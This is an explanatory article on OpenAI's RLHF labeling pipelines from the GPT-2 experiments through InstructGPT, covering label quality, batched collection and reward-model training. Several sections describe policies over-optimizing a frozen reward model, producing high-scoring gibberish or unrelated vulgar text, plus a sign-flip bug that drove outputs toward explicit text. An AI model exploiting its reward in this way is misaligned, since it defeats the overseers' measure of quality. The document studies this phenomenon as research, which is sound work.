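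Machine learning faults, such as a badly chosen learning rate, were hard to find for a similar reason. To test a change to one setting of the reward model, a researcher wants to retrain it on the same data and compare the results. In an online run, the change also alters the policy, which alters the data collected next. The team often had to switch to offline work to find a fault, for instance by training a reward model on its own, and then went back to the online system until the next problem appeared.

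Both difficulties would have remained if labelers had answered instantly.

### A reversed sign that ran overnight

One bug showed how far a run could go wrong before a researcher looked at it. While reorganizing the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This mistake usually produces gibberish, because reversing the whole reward gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which pays the policy to move away from natural text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The simplest reading is that the two reversals canceled for the penalty but not for the score:

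R = −r − β log(π/ρ)

Training now rewarded text that people would dislike but that still read naturally. Labelers on the sentiment task had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

OpenAI never published the exact code change. *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, a video script by Jai and Writer, suggests that someone may have deleted a single minus sign. It also describes a feedback loop in which each explicit continuation that labelers rejected made the reward model better at detecting what they disliked, and the reversed sign pushed the policy further toward it. The loop is plausible if the run was online, though a frozen reward model that already scored explicit text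 low could have caused the same failure.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labelers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory worker stop the production line. This implies that labelers were reading the output while the researchers slept but couldn't halt the run. Online labeling requires people to read outputs during training, while training against a frozen reward model does not. This is an advantage here only if the labelers can raise an alarm.

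### What Scale AI gave up to answer in half an hour

On most projects, Scale AI sent each task to several people, who either reviewed one another's work or answered separately. It also held back finished tasks while it gathered more evidence about each worker, then sent the doubtful tasks out again. These checks could take days, so the company dropped both to meet OpenAI's deadline and returned each label as soon as one person had answered.

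It relied instead on benchmark questions, whose answers it already knew:

1. A small group of trusted labelers learned the task from written instructions and example comparisons made by the researchers.
2. They answered queries built from the starting model's outputs. If nearly all of them picked the same output, the query became a benchmark question.
3. Once there were enough benchmark questions, Scale AI admitted a larger group of freelancers and mixed these questions with their real queries.
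4. A confidence model, which is a running estimate of each worker's reliability, used the benchmark answers to decide whom to remove.

At first, every worker received benchmark questions at the same fixed rate, and the accuracy estimates were slow to change when someone's work got worse. Scale AI then began sending more benchmark questions to any worker whose accuracy seemed to be falling.

The system still needed several wrong answers to distinguish a poor worker from an unlucky one, and that worker's real labels went to OpenAI in the meantime. As an invented example, suppose that one question in ten is a benchmark, that good workers get 80 percent of benchmarks right, and that a worker who guesses gets 25 percent. Starting from even odds, it takes about seven benchmark answers to reach 99 percent confidence that someone is guessing, and by then the guesser has returned about 60 real labels.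 A careless worker who gets 70 percent right can do more damage because they are much harder to identify. That takes about 160 benchmarks, by which time the worker has returned nearly 1,500 real labels, more than a quarter of a 5,000-label style run.

Scale AI described the benchmarks as a way to guarantee that it never returned work from labelers below its quality threshold. Ziegler and colleagues report that they had already received some poor workers' answers, and had sometimes trained the reward model on them, before Scale AI caught the worker. Both accounts could be true if Scale AI applied the threshold to its current estimate of a worker's quality, since that estimate could fall after the worker's answers had been returned. Deleting the bad labels could repair the next reward model, but it would not undo the policy updates already made against the old one. If Scale AI had held the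 labels back for a few days, it could have replaced the bad ones before any training took place.

### Benchmarks that stopped resembling the work

The benchmark questions were also easier than the real ones. Trusted labelers agreed most often when one output was clearly best, so few close calls became benchmarks, and a worker could pass without judging close calls well. Scale AI accepted this because it wanted to remove careless workers without penalizing differences of taste.

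Some workers found shortcuts. On the descriptiveness task, the most descriptive continuation was usually the longest, so a worker could always pick the longest, stay within the quality limit, and earn more by working faster. When Scale AI noticed that quality and average time per task had both dropped, it added benchmark questions in which the longest option was wrong.

Labeling during training also made the benchmarks a weaker check on workers. All the benchmarks contained outputs of the starting model. At the beginning of a run, the real queries did too, so workers could not tell them apart. Ziegler and colleagues note that the benchmarks became distinguishable as the policy changed. A worker could then be careful only on the benchmarks. Even an honest worker's benchmark score became less informative, because it measured skill at judging a kind of text that appeared less often in the real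 queries as training went on.

An earlier version of the task had workers rate outputs from 1 to 10, which made checking harder still. Two good workers could use the scale differently, and if most scores were 7 or 8, someone could fool the filter with a simple strategy. The ratings also drifted during training as workers adjusted to the policy's newer outputs. Having workers choose the best of four outputs stopped this drift, but they still often had to choose between outputs of similar quality.

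As further safeguards, Scale AI set alerts for unusual changes in agreement, speed or throughput, and every day it had workers relabel a small sample that the researchers had labeled themselves. Even so, OpenAI reports that the team often discovered drops in quality only after a run had ended. The checks also required labels that the published totals leave out. For a short run, the quality-control questions could easily outnumber the labels the experiment needed, although Scale AI could spread this extra labeling over several tasks by keeping workers who had proved reliable.

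### How often people agreed

After collecting the data, the researchers measured its quality on two tasks. For each task, they took 100 queries that five labelers had answered, and two of the researchers labeled each query as well. All the outputs came from the starting model. The table shows the chance that two people picked the same output out of four.

| Who is compared | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
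| Two random guesses | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% | 46 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% | 38 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% | 61 ± 5% |

The paper's main text gives 38 and 46 percent as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but the table in its appendix lists these as the figures for two labelers.

Even the researchers who designed the tasks disagreed with each other on almost four in ten queries. They explain that a summary can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but clumsy, and that honest people weigh these faults differently. This made it hard to tell a careless labeler from one with different priorities.

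A simple calculation suggests that the labelers' errors differed between the two tasks. Assume that each query has one best output, that a researcher finds it with probability p and a labeler with probability q, and that anyone who misses it picks evenly among the other three. A researcher and a labeler then agree with probability:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/3

On sentiment, the agreement within each group implies that p is about 0.78 and q about 0.56. The formula then predicts 47 percent agreement between the groups, close to the observed 44 percent, so random mistakes can explain the sentiment results. On TL;DR, p is about 0.77 and q about 0.65, which predicts 53 percent agreement, but the observed figure is only 38 percent. The labelers probably shared a standard that the researchers did not, though with a sample of 100 queries, chance may explain some of the gap.

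Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but doesn't remove a preference that labelers share. John Schulman, who led the development of PPO at OpenAI, said on the podcast TalkRL that a large noisy dataset can be as good as a small clean one, and that he worried more about consistent biases, such as people's preference for longer answers.

The quality of subjective labels remains difficult to check. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) notes that these labels have no correct answers and that the link between label quality and the finished model's performance is unclear. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found that filters designed for tasks with one right answer distort the range of opinion on subjective ones. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found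 that removing the most inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

### How the summarizer learned to copy

The online summarizer copied 71 percent of its sentences whole on TL;DR and 98 percent on CNN/Daily Mail, but it copied somewhat selectively. On CNN/Daily Mail, 78 percent of its summaries began with the article's first three words, but only 1.4 percent did when those words were an uninformative lead-in. The starting model also skipped such openings, so the summarizer may not have learned this from the labels.

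Labelers liked the copying. The table shows how often they preferred the first summary in each row to the second. "First three sentences" means the opening of the source text, copied without a model. The "combined model" was trained on human-written summaries and then on 60,000 labels.

| Comparison | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Online model over human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences over human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
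| First three sentences over online model | 55% | 60% |
| Online model over combined model | 80% | 74% |

The researchers disagreed with these verdicts because they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They offered two explanations. First, the instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The combined model copied far less, but it was also often inaccurate. On TL;DR it copied 6 percent of its sentences, and 11 of 30 checked summaries were accurate. On CNN/Daily Mail it copied 30 percent, and 20 of 30 were accurate. Second, copied sentences are faster to check, because a labeler only has to find them in the source, while checking a paraphrase requires understanding both texts. A labeler who wants to finish quickly can choose whichever summary copies.

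A later check partly supports the labelers. Stiennon and colleagues examined judgments by their own labelers, who also preferred the first three sentences of CNN/Daily Mail articles to the human-written summaries. The preference was strong in 20 of 143 cases. Of the 20 human-written summaries in those cases, 13 left out a key point and 10 included information not in the article, so the researchers considered these preferences reasonable. On TL;DR, however, simple copying did poorly with the later labelers. The 97 percent preference for it in 2019 therefore looks much more like a labeling failure than the CNN/Daily Mail result does.

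Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to detect and penalize the shortcut because online collection had made quality control harder. The benchmarks probably helped little, because the starting model rarely copied and so few test questions would have exposed a labeler who always picked a copy. When that model did copy, it was accurate, so the shortcut often gave the right answer.

The team measured progress by the policy's win rate against the starting model. This measure had the same flaw, because if labelers favored copies, the win rate rose as the policy copied more. By the end, the online model beat the starting model on 96 percent of TL;DR posts and 91 percent of news articles. The same preference also kept shaping new reward models, and the team had no scheduled break to review the labels and rewrite the instructions.

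Slower collection would have provided such a break, but labelers would still have needed instructions on how to treat copying. No experiment separated the effect of the deadline from that of the instructions, so the claim that online collection made the failure worse rests on the researchers' judgment.

### Why the deadline could not simply be relaxed

The team could not have kept the online system while giving Scale AI more time to check labels. With about 1,000 queries outstanding and a half-hour turnaround, labelers can return about 2,000 labels an hour, enough to collect 60,000 in 30 hours. If checking extends the turnaround to a day, the same queue yields only about 1,000 labels a day, and the run takes two months.

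A longer queue would restore the speed but make the labels stale. Finishing in three days with a one-day turnaround would require about 20,000 outstanding queries, a third of all the labels in the run. Labelers would then judge outputs from a much earlier policy. This is close to collecting labels in batches, but with all the complexity of the online software.

Response time therefore limited the team, mainly by forcing it to give up checks rather than by leaving computers idle. Labelers sometimes had to wait for more queries from OpenAI, so Scale AI gave them copies of old projects to keep them in practice.

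### The proposal to collect in batches

Ziegler and colleagues called batched collection "the right middle ground" between online and offline. They proposed taking the first batch from the starting model and each later batch from the newly trained policy, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains. The team could still train each new reward model from scratch on all the labels so far, which takes little compute because human labels are expensive and the dataset is therefore small.

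Each batch could take far longer to label than an online query, leaving time for second opinions and for removing a poor worker's answers before training. Trusted labelers could also draw benchmark questions from the same batch as the real work, so the two would look alike. Separate stages would simplify the software and let a researcher rerun the reward model on fixed data without disturbing the policy.

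The researchers also wanted to make the judgments less ambiguous. A labeler could describe what was wrong with a summary or suggest a correction, instead of choosing the best summary from several. Two labelers who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real, which makes their work easier to check.

The team had not tested batched collection on GPT-2, but they cited dialogue simulations by Li and colleagues as evidence that collecting labels in rounds could work as well as labeling continuously. They adopted batched collection in their next summarization project.

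Batches would also let the team use active learning, in which the developer chooses the examples that should teach a model the most. Existing methods for choosing a batch apply to the reward model because it is trained by ordinary supervised learning, with the policy's outputs as the pool of candidates. Ziegler and colleagues list three kinds, based on the model's uncertainty, how strongly an example would change the model, and how easily a classifier can distinguish the example from those already labeled.

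Uncertainty is the simplest to calculate. If the reward model gives each of four summaries a 25 percent chance of being chosen, the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options. If it gives one summary 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, the entropy is 0.17 nats, and a label would probably add little information. But entropy can also be high because the summaries are about equally good, and labelers disagree most in those cases. A batch chosen by uncertainty alone could therefore use up much of the labeling budget on questions with no clear answer.

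## The 2020 summarization project and its move to batches

Stiennon and colleagues put the batch proposal into practice within a year of the GPT-2 paper. Six of the eight GPT-2 researchers worked on the new project, which again used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The team stopped collecting labels during training and managed the labelers much more closely, and this time labelers and researchers largely agreed on what a good summary was. The team also changed the models and parts of the training method, so it is hard to say how much the batches contributed.

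### Alternating between labeling and training

The researchers first trained a language model to imitate the human-written summaries of about 117,000 posts. They then repeated three steps:

1. Sample summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, the supervised starting model and the human-written reference, and send labelers a large batch of pairs.
2. Train a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far.
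3. Freeze the reward model and train a policy against it with PPO for one million episodes.

In the GPT-2 system, a shortage of labels could pause the policy's training. In the summarization project, each training run used only labels that had already been collected. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *on learning to summarize* (2020) that people labeled several batches over the project, but each policy was trained against a single, unchanging reward model. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), thought the main advantage was practical, because researchers can examine a large batch as a whole before training on it.

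Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted each policy from the supervised model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) later tested both choices in a controlled experiment. It ran four rounds on small models, with comparisons on 1,000 prompts per round and a larger reward model in place of labelers. Training on all the comparisons worked better than using only the latest ones or an equal-sized sample from every round. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable way to begin each round, because policies that continued from the previous round's policy often could not recover from early over-optimization.

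### What the researchers did with the extra time

OpenAI had named data quality as the limiting factor in its GPT-2 experiments, so the team put much of its effort into improving it. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through outside vendors and paid them by the hour rather than by the number of summaries they judged. Hourly pay removed one incentive for the shortcuts workers took in 2019, when they could earn more by answering faster.

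Before hiring most of the labelers, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early labelers, and wrote instructions based on what they learned. New labelers then went through paid training on a shared set of posts. For some posts, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough went on to the real work.

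For each comparison, a labeler first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they seemed to mean. A reader who knows the story can fill in what a vague summary leaves out, so reading the summaries first exposes ambiguities. The labeler then read the post and marked a preference on a nine-point scale, from strong confidence that one summary was better to strong confidence that the other was.

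This scale explains a result that puzzled researchers at Hugging Face, who retrained reward models on the released labels. Their largest model agreed with labelers on 80 percent of the comparisons marked 1 and 77 percent of those marked 9, but on only 58 or 59 percent of those marked 4 or 6. The researchers read a 1 as very low confidence and could not explain the high accuracy on those comparisons. On the scale Stiennon and colleagues describe, 1 and 9 both mean a clear preference, and the close calls are in the middle.

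Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these calibration questions to measure agreement and to show labelers where they differed from others. They also answered some questions themselves, ran a shared chat room, held office hours and arranged video calls about disputed cases. They kept good labelers throughout the project and dismissed the weakest.

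Labelers' standards can shift over months even if they work carefully. Most batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the human-written references to detect such shifts. Because neither source changed, a change in how often labelers preferred one to the other would suggest that their standards had shifted. That rate stayed roughly constant.

Some of this would have been possible in an online system. Hourly pay and a training course do not depend on how quickly labels come back, and writing a first impression adds only minutes. The checks after labeling needed a slower schedule, which let the researchers compare answers to shared questions and act on the results before training a reward model on those answers.

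When three labelers answered the same question, their majority choice matched the researchers' choice 77 percent of the time, against 72 percent for a single labeler. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one label for most comparisons, because they preferred having more comparisons to having more reliable ones.

### How closely labelers matched the researchers

Labelers agreed with researchers on 77 percent (±2) of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent (±4). The 2019 figures look much lower partly because those labelers chose among four summaries rather than two, so random guesses would match 25 percent of the time rather than 50. The two years can be compared by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the maximum possible gain over chance. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

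| TL;DR summaries | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 46% (main text) or 38% (appendix) | 77% |
| Two researchers, corrected for chance | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| A researcher and a labeler, corrected for chance | 0.28 or 0.17 | 0.54 |

By this measure, the researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, so the task had not become much clearer. The labelers of 2019 started at nearly three fifths of the researchers' level according to the GPT-2 paper's main text, or about a third according to its appendix. By 2020, the labelers at least matched the researchers' level.

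The comparison makes agreement in the 2020 project look slightly higher than it was. Stiennon and colleagues left out cases in which someone had no preference, and the 77 percent comes only from pairs of summaries by one supervised model, the type of pair that researchers had labeled most. For the whole training set they estimate 73 percent, or 0.46 after the correction. Agreement fell to about 65 percent for the least skilled labelers on the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same policy trained with reinforcement learning. As a policy improves and its outputs become more alike, its newest outputs may therefore be the most useful to label and the hardest to label well.

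### Four reward models and where their comparisons came from

The main text of the paper did not make the amount of labeling easy to find. One conference reviewer, in the reviews published with NeurIPS's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), could not work out the total number of judgments and asked whether readers had to add up a column in the appendix. The appendix lists the sources of the summaries behind each reward model, and adding up the counts gives four generations:

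| Reward model | Comparisons so far | Newly added | New ones with a reinforcement-learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,800 | 10,800 | none |
| Second | 41,900 | 31,100 | none |
| Third | 47,100 | 5,200 | about half |
| Fourth | 64,700 | 17,600 | 69% |

The sum is close to the total of 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues report. About 23 percent of the comparisons, or 14,900, include at least one summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The last round supplied about 12,100 of these, which leaves about 2,700 for the third round.

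So almost two thirds of the comparisons came in before labelers had seen any output from a reinforcement-learned policy. Some of the early summaries had nevertheless gone through a mild form of optimization called best-of-N sampling, in which the supervised model writes N summaries and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The KL divergence this produces is approximately:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

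With eight summaries, that is 2.08 − 0.88, or 1.2 nats. Best-of-N sampling therefore let labelers see what the first reward model scored highly without a reinforcement learning run, but only among outputs close to the starting model's.

Stiennon and colleagues write that they chose which policies to sample from in each round as the project went along, and that a simpler, more systematic approach could probably reproduce their results. Later reward models also benefited from better training settings and cleaner data, so the differences between generations do not reflect new labels alone.

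The released data shows the same lack of a plan. Hugging Face counted 47 pairings of summary sources in the training comparisons and 241 in the validation comparisons, which are used for testing. The validation data alone has sixteen internal batch numbers between 6 and 22, so labelers received many more batches than there were generations of reward models, although some batches may have been only for evaluation. Hugging Face found little documentation of the batches. The released training file has 92,858 comparisons, about 28,000 more than the fourth reward model used.

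Stiennon and colleagues call their setting "offline", which therefore meant collecting batches in irregular rounds rather than collecting a single batch. OpenAI's next summarization project also collected data in batches, but in more regular rounds. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes many rounds of reward learning and reinforcement learning, with labelers comparing outputs of the current best policy.

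### How good the summaries were

Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human-written references 61 percent of the time. The rate was 43 percent for a model about ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the references, and 70 percent for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model.

Part of the gain came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the policies moved toward the longest summaries allowed. Adjusting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's preference rate from 70 percent to 65 percent. Labelers gave its summaries a perfect overall score of seven out of seven 45 percent of the time, but they still found some inaccurate summaries. The model was not trained on news summaries, yet labelers rated its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles above the human-written ones after adjusting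 for length.

Most of the people who judged the finished models had also provided labels to train them. In *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist compares this to testing a model on its own training data, because a model tuned to someone's preferences should please that person more than a model trained without those preferences. This objection weakens the comparison with the supervised models but does not invalidate it. In the main evaluation, labelers agreed with researchers 73 percent of the time, so the models had not merely learned a taste that only the labelers held. In 2019, by contrast, the researchers thought the labelers' favorite summaries were mediocre.

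### Pushing a frozen reward model too far

Between rounds of labeling, nobody could correct the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues measured this risk by training several policies against a frozen third-generation reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

One extra point from the reward model offsets 1/β nats of divergence from the starting model, where β is the strength of the penalty. That is 20 nats at β = 0.05, the value Hugging Face used in its reproduction, and 100 nats at β = 0.01.

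With a strong penalty, the summaries improved on those of the supervised model. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries leveled off and then fell. Eventually the scores became anti-correlated with human judgment. OpenAI reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted score as the top 1 percent of the human-written references. Beyond that point, the reward model was scoring text unlike almost anything in its training data.

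The over-optimized summaries were plainly bad. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics was a string of misspelled complaints about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby, followed by a vulgar demand to change some policy. Other summaries from this experiment ended with much the same demand, which had nothing to do with the posts. Presumably labelers had never had the chance to reject it because earlier summarization policies did not write it.

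Readers of the blog post discussed why frozen reward models had worked when they had been inadequate in the 2017 experiments. One suggested that the KL penalty made the difference, since the 2017 system had none. The over-optimization experiment supports this, because weakening the penalty brought back the bizarre behavior. But the penalty cannot explain the improvement over 2019, because Ziegler and colleagues had used one too.

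A normal penalty doesn't always prevent the problem either. Hugging Face trained a one-billion-parameter policy four times with the same settings but different random seeds. Two of the runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats and earned higher total rewards, even with the penalty included. But the language model GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the references less than 20 percent of the time, and some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. Only the outside judge revealed the failure, because the training reward looked healthy in both runs. Collecting labels in batches lets people inspect a policy before labeling more of its outputs, but it doesn't stop a run from going wrong. Anthropic later looked for such failures by checking one reward model's scores against another's.

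Stiennon and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with the fourth reward model, so it is unclear how much further a policy could have been optimized with the last 17,600 comparisons. Simulations by Wolf and colleagues give a rough idea. In the first round, the policy's true score collapsed below zero once its divergence passed about 200 nats, while in the fourth round it stayed positive. This held even when the reward model trained on the same number of comparisons in every round, so the newer comparisons helped by covering newer behavior, not only by enlarging the dataset. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four.

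### How much batching explains

The 2020 summaries were clearly better than those of 2019, but the two projects differed in much more than the timing of labels:

| | GPT-2 project, 2019 | Summarization project, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | during training | in batches |
| Policy size (parameters) | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point in the main runs | pretrained model | supervised summarizer |
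| Labelers | Scale AI's freelancers, on a half-hour deadline | about 80 contractors under close supervision |
| Question | best of four summaries | better of two, with confidence |
| Network estimating the expected score | shared with the policy | separate |
| Longest summary | 75 tokens | 48 tokens |

No experiment varied the timing while holding everything else fixed. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the researchers had tested their apparent claim that offline feedback was better than online feedback, and another wanted a direct comparison with the 2019 system. Both raised their scores after the researchers replied, but the published paper has no such comparison.

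The supervised starting point probably explains much of the decline in copying. In 2019, training on labels had greatly increased copying, whereas Stiennon and colleagues found that their feedback models copied less from the posts than the pretrained models did. However, one model that Ziegler and colleagues trained from a supervised start also copied little, even though it learned from online labels. So batches were not necessary to avoid wholesale copying, although that earlier model was often inaccurate.

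Model size also helped. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of a reward model raised its accuracy on validation comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. At that rate, going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters, about three doublings, would add 5 or 6 points. Going to 1.3 billion, less than one doubling, would add little more than 1 point, so the size of the reward model is a weak explanation for the smaller model's success. This estimate doesn't account for the size of the policy, and a larger policy may also write better.

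Stiennon and colleagues did test the effect of using separate networks on its own. The network that estimates the expected score worked better when it was separate from the policy, because its early updates could no longer damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. The separation also let them initialize this network from the reward model. This improvement doesn't depend on when people label, so an online system could have used it too.

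Batching most likely helped by improving label quality. The labelers' agreement with researchers rose sharply, and on TL;DR the new labelers no longer favored a simple copy of the opening sentences. But the team had also changed whom it hired, how it paid them and what it told them. In the blog discussion, one commenter credited mostly better labels and larger models. Another had tried the 2019 method on music, rating the samples personally, and got poor results. They suspected that the smaller model could not learn such subtle preferences from so few examples. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that good labels alone were not enough.

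The project shows that batched labels can train a very good summarizer, which the 2017 experiments had given reason to doubt. We cannot conclude from it that online labels of the same quality would have done worse.

### What the project cost

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, which would take five days on 64 graphics processors. A NeurIPS reviewer assumed that the team had repeated such runs many times during development and noted that most researchers could not afford this.

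The training labels took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a great deal of the researchers' own. Even 2,000 hours spread over 64,832 comparisons would be nearly two minutes each, compared with three to five seconds for the game clips of 2017. A labeler could still have made such a judgment within half an hour, but the researchers could not have checked it in that time the way they did in this project.

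Labelers could have written new summaries for a supervised model to imitate instead of comparing existing ones. OpenAI did not test whether this would have been a better use of their time for a similar budget, because collecting the summaries would have cost too much.

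## InstructGPT and training mostly on comparisons of earlier models

OpenAI next applied the method to general requests, such as writing a story, rewriting a letter or answering a question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters trained this way. All three sizes used the same frozen reward model. Most of the comparisons used to train it were between answers from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the policies learned mainly from judgments of earlier models' answers.

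### Three sets of prompts

The project needed human work for two of its three training stages:

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | a model answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | none | 31,144 | nothing |

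The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate the labelers' own answers, called demonstrations. There were fewer separate demonstrations than the number in the first row, because the team made several training items from a single instruction by combining it with different examples. The other two stages worked much as they did in the 2020 project.

About 40 contractors, hired through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, did the labeling and most of the evaluation. The researchers supervised them closely, as in the 2020 project, and added a screening test, mainly to find people who recognized sensitive or harmful text. To save money, they had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

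Labelers who supplied training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent (±1.5) of the time. A second group, which took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3 percent (±1.3). Ouyang and colleagues don't explain why the unscreened group agreed more. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the models had not simply learned the preferences of the labelers who supplied their training data.

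InstructGPT's reward model predicted preferences about as well as labelers agreed with each other. In a test that left out one group of labelers at a time, it predicted the preferences of labelers in its training data with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of the left-out labelers with 69.6 percent accuracy. These comparisons came from the same collection as the training data, so the test doesn't measure how accurate the reward model remained on a policy's answers late in reinforcement learning.

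### Ranking up to nine answers at once

To collect comparisons faster, the team had labelers rank K answers to the same prompt, with K between 4 and 9. A ranking contains one comparison for every pair of answers:

number of comparisons = K(K − 1)/2

Four answers give 6 comparisons, and nine give 36. The labeler reads the prompt and each answer once, whereas separate pairs would repeat both. Prompts in the reward model's training set averaged 199 tokens. The paper doesn't give the length of the ranked answers, but labelers' own answers to customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens. If the ranked answers were about as long, the reading would be:

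| Answers | Comparisons | Tokens read for one ranking | Tokens read for separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 551 | 2,250 |
| 9 | 36 | 991 | 13,500 |

Ranking nine answers would cut the reading by a factor of almost 14. It probably saved less time than that, because a labeler has to look back at earlier answers to place a new one. Before ranking, labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered a series of yes-or-no questions about it, and that work grows with the number of answers.

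The 36 comparisons also carry less information than 36 independent ones. If there are no ties, the eight comparisons between neighbors in the ranking determine the other 28. A labeler who misreads one answer can get up to eight comparisons wrong.

This overlap caused trouble in training. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each answer appears in K − 1 comparisons, so with nine answers the model could train on the same text in eight separate updates. They solved the problem by putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update, with this loss for each prompt:

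loss = −[2/(K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The sum runs over every pair of answers to the prompt, and the fraction in front turns it into an average, so a prompt with 36 comparisons counts as much as one with 6. The change stopped the overfitting and made the reward model much more accurate on validation data. It also reduced computing time, because the model processes each answer once and reuses the score in every comparison. Each update covered 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons.

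The rankings for the 33,207 training prompts contain about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the team dropped. The fourth reward model of the 2020 project used 64,832 comparisons, which came from about twice as many labeling tasks as these rankings did.

Ranking increases throughput but lengthens turnaround time, because a labeler who has to read and rate nine answers returns the first usable comparison later than one who judges a single pair. In the 2019 system, longer tasks could have delayed training or made the labels staler. With batched collection, the extra minutes per task hardly matter if the whole batch finishes sooner.

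### A slower loop through OpenAI's customers

Many of the prompts came from people using an earlier InstructGPT model, which created a second feedback loop around the labeling:

1. Labelers wrote the first prompts themselves, because GPT-3's users seldom typed plain instructions. Some prompts were free inventions, some paired an instruction with several examples, and some followed uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.
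2. OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT model on demonstrations alone and released it to customers.
3. Customers tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. A notice told them that OpenAI might train on their prompts.
4. The team removed near-duplicates and personal information, kept at most about 200 prompts per customer, and used the rest to train new models.

According to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI released the first model in this loop in January 2021. It announced the model's successors a year later, on January 27, 2022. Faster labelers could have shortened only part of that year, since OpenAI also had to release a model and wait for people to use it.

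The loop updated the prompts, but updating the answers would have required fresh comparisons. Both prompts and answers can drift away from a reward model's training data. People ask more of a model once it follows instructions, so their requests may change even if the policy's style of answering does not. Customers supplied 80 percent of the prompts for the reward model and all of them for reinforcement learning.

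A comparison with public datasets suggests that realistic prompts mattered. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks phrased as instructions. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to InstructGPT's supervised baseline 30 percent of the time, and the T0 model 27 percent of the time. The baseline was not trained on comparisons, so reinforcement learning cannot explain its advantage. About 57 percent of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18 percent asked for classification or question answering. The baseline was also trained to imitate labelers' demonstrations, so the prompts may account for only part of the gap.

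### Why older comparisons may have been enough

Ouyang and colleagues write that labeling and reinforcement learning "can be iterated continuously", with new comparisons of the best current policy each time. In practice, most of their comparisons came from supervised models and some from policies trained with PPO. They give no reason for this balance, but several possible reasons can be inferred from their training settings.

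The policies began from a strong supervised model. In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an interview with two of the InstructGPT researchers, Ryan Lowe explains that demonstrations can change a model's behavior drastically, while rankings make finer adjustments. He says that ranking a model's bad summaries against each other is not very useful, and that it is better to show the model good ones first. A policy that already follows instructions may not need to move far from the answers labelers have ranked. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the KL divergence their policies reached, so nobody outside OpenAI can check how far they moved.

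The KL penalty, with β set at 0.02, also limited how far the policy moved from its starting point. Labelers gave the highest quality ratings when β was around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ratings when it was 0 or 2. The poor result at 0 is the best evidence in the paper that the reward model was unreliable far from its training data. At 2, the penalty probably kept the policy too close to its starting point to improve much.

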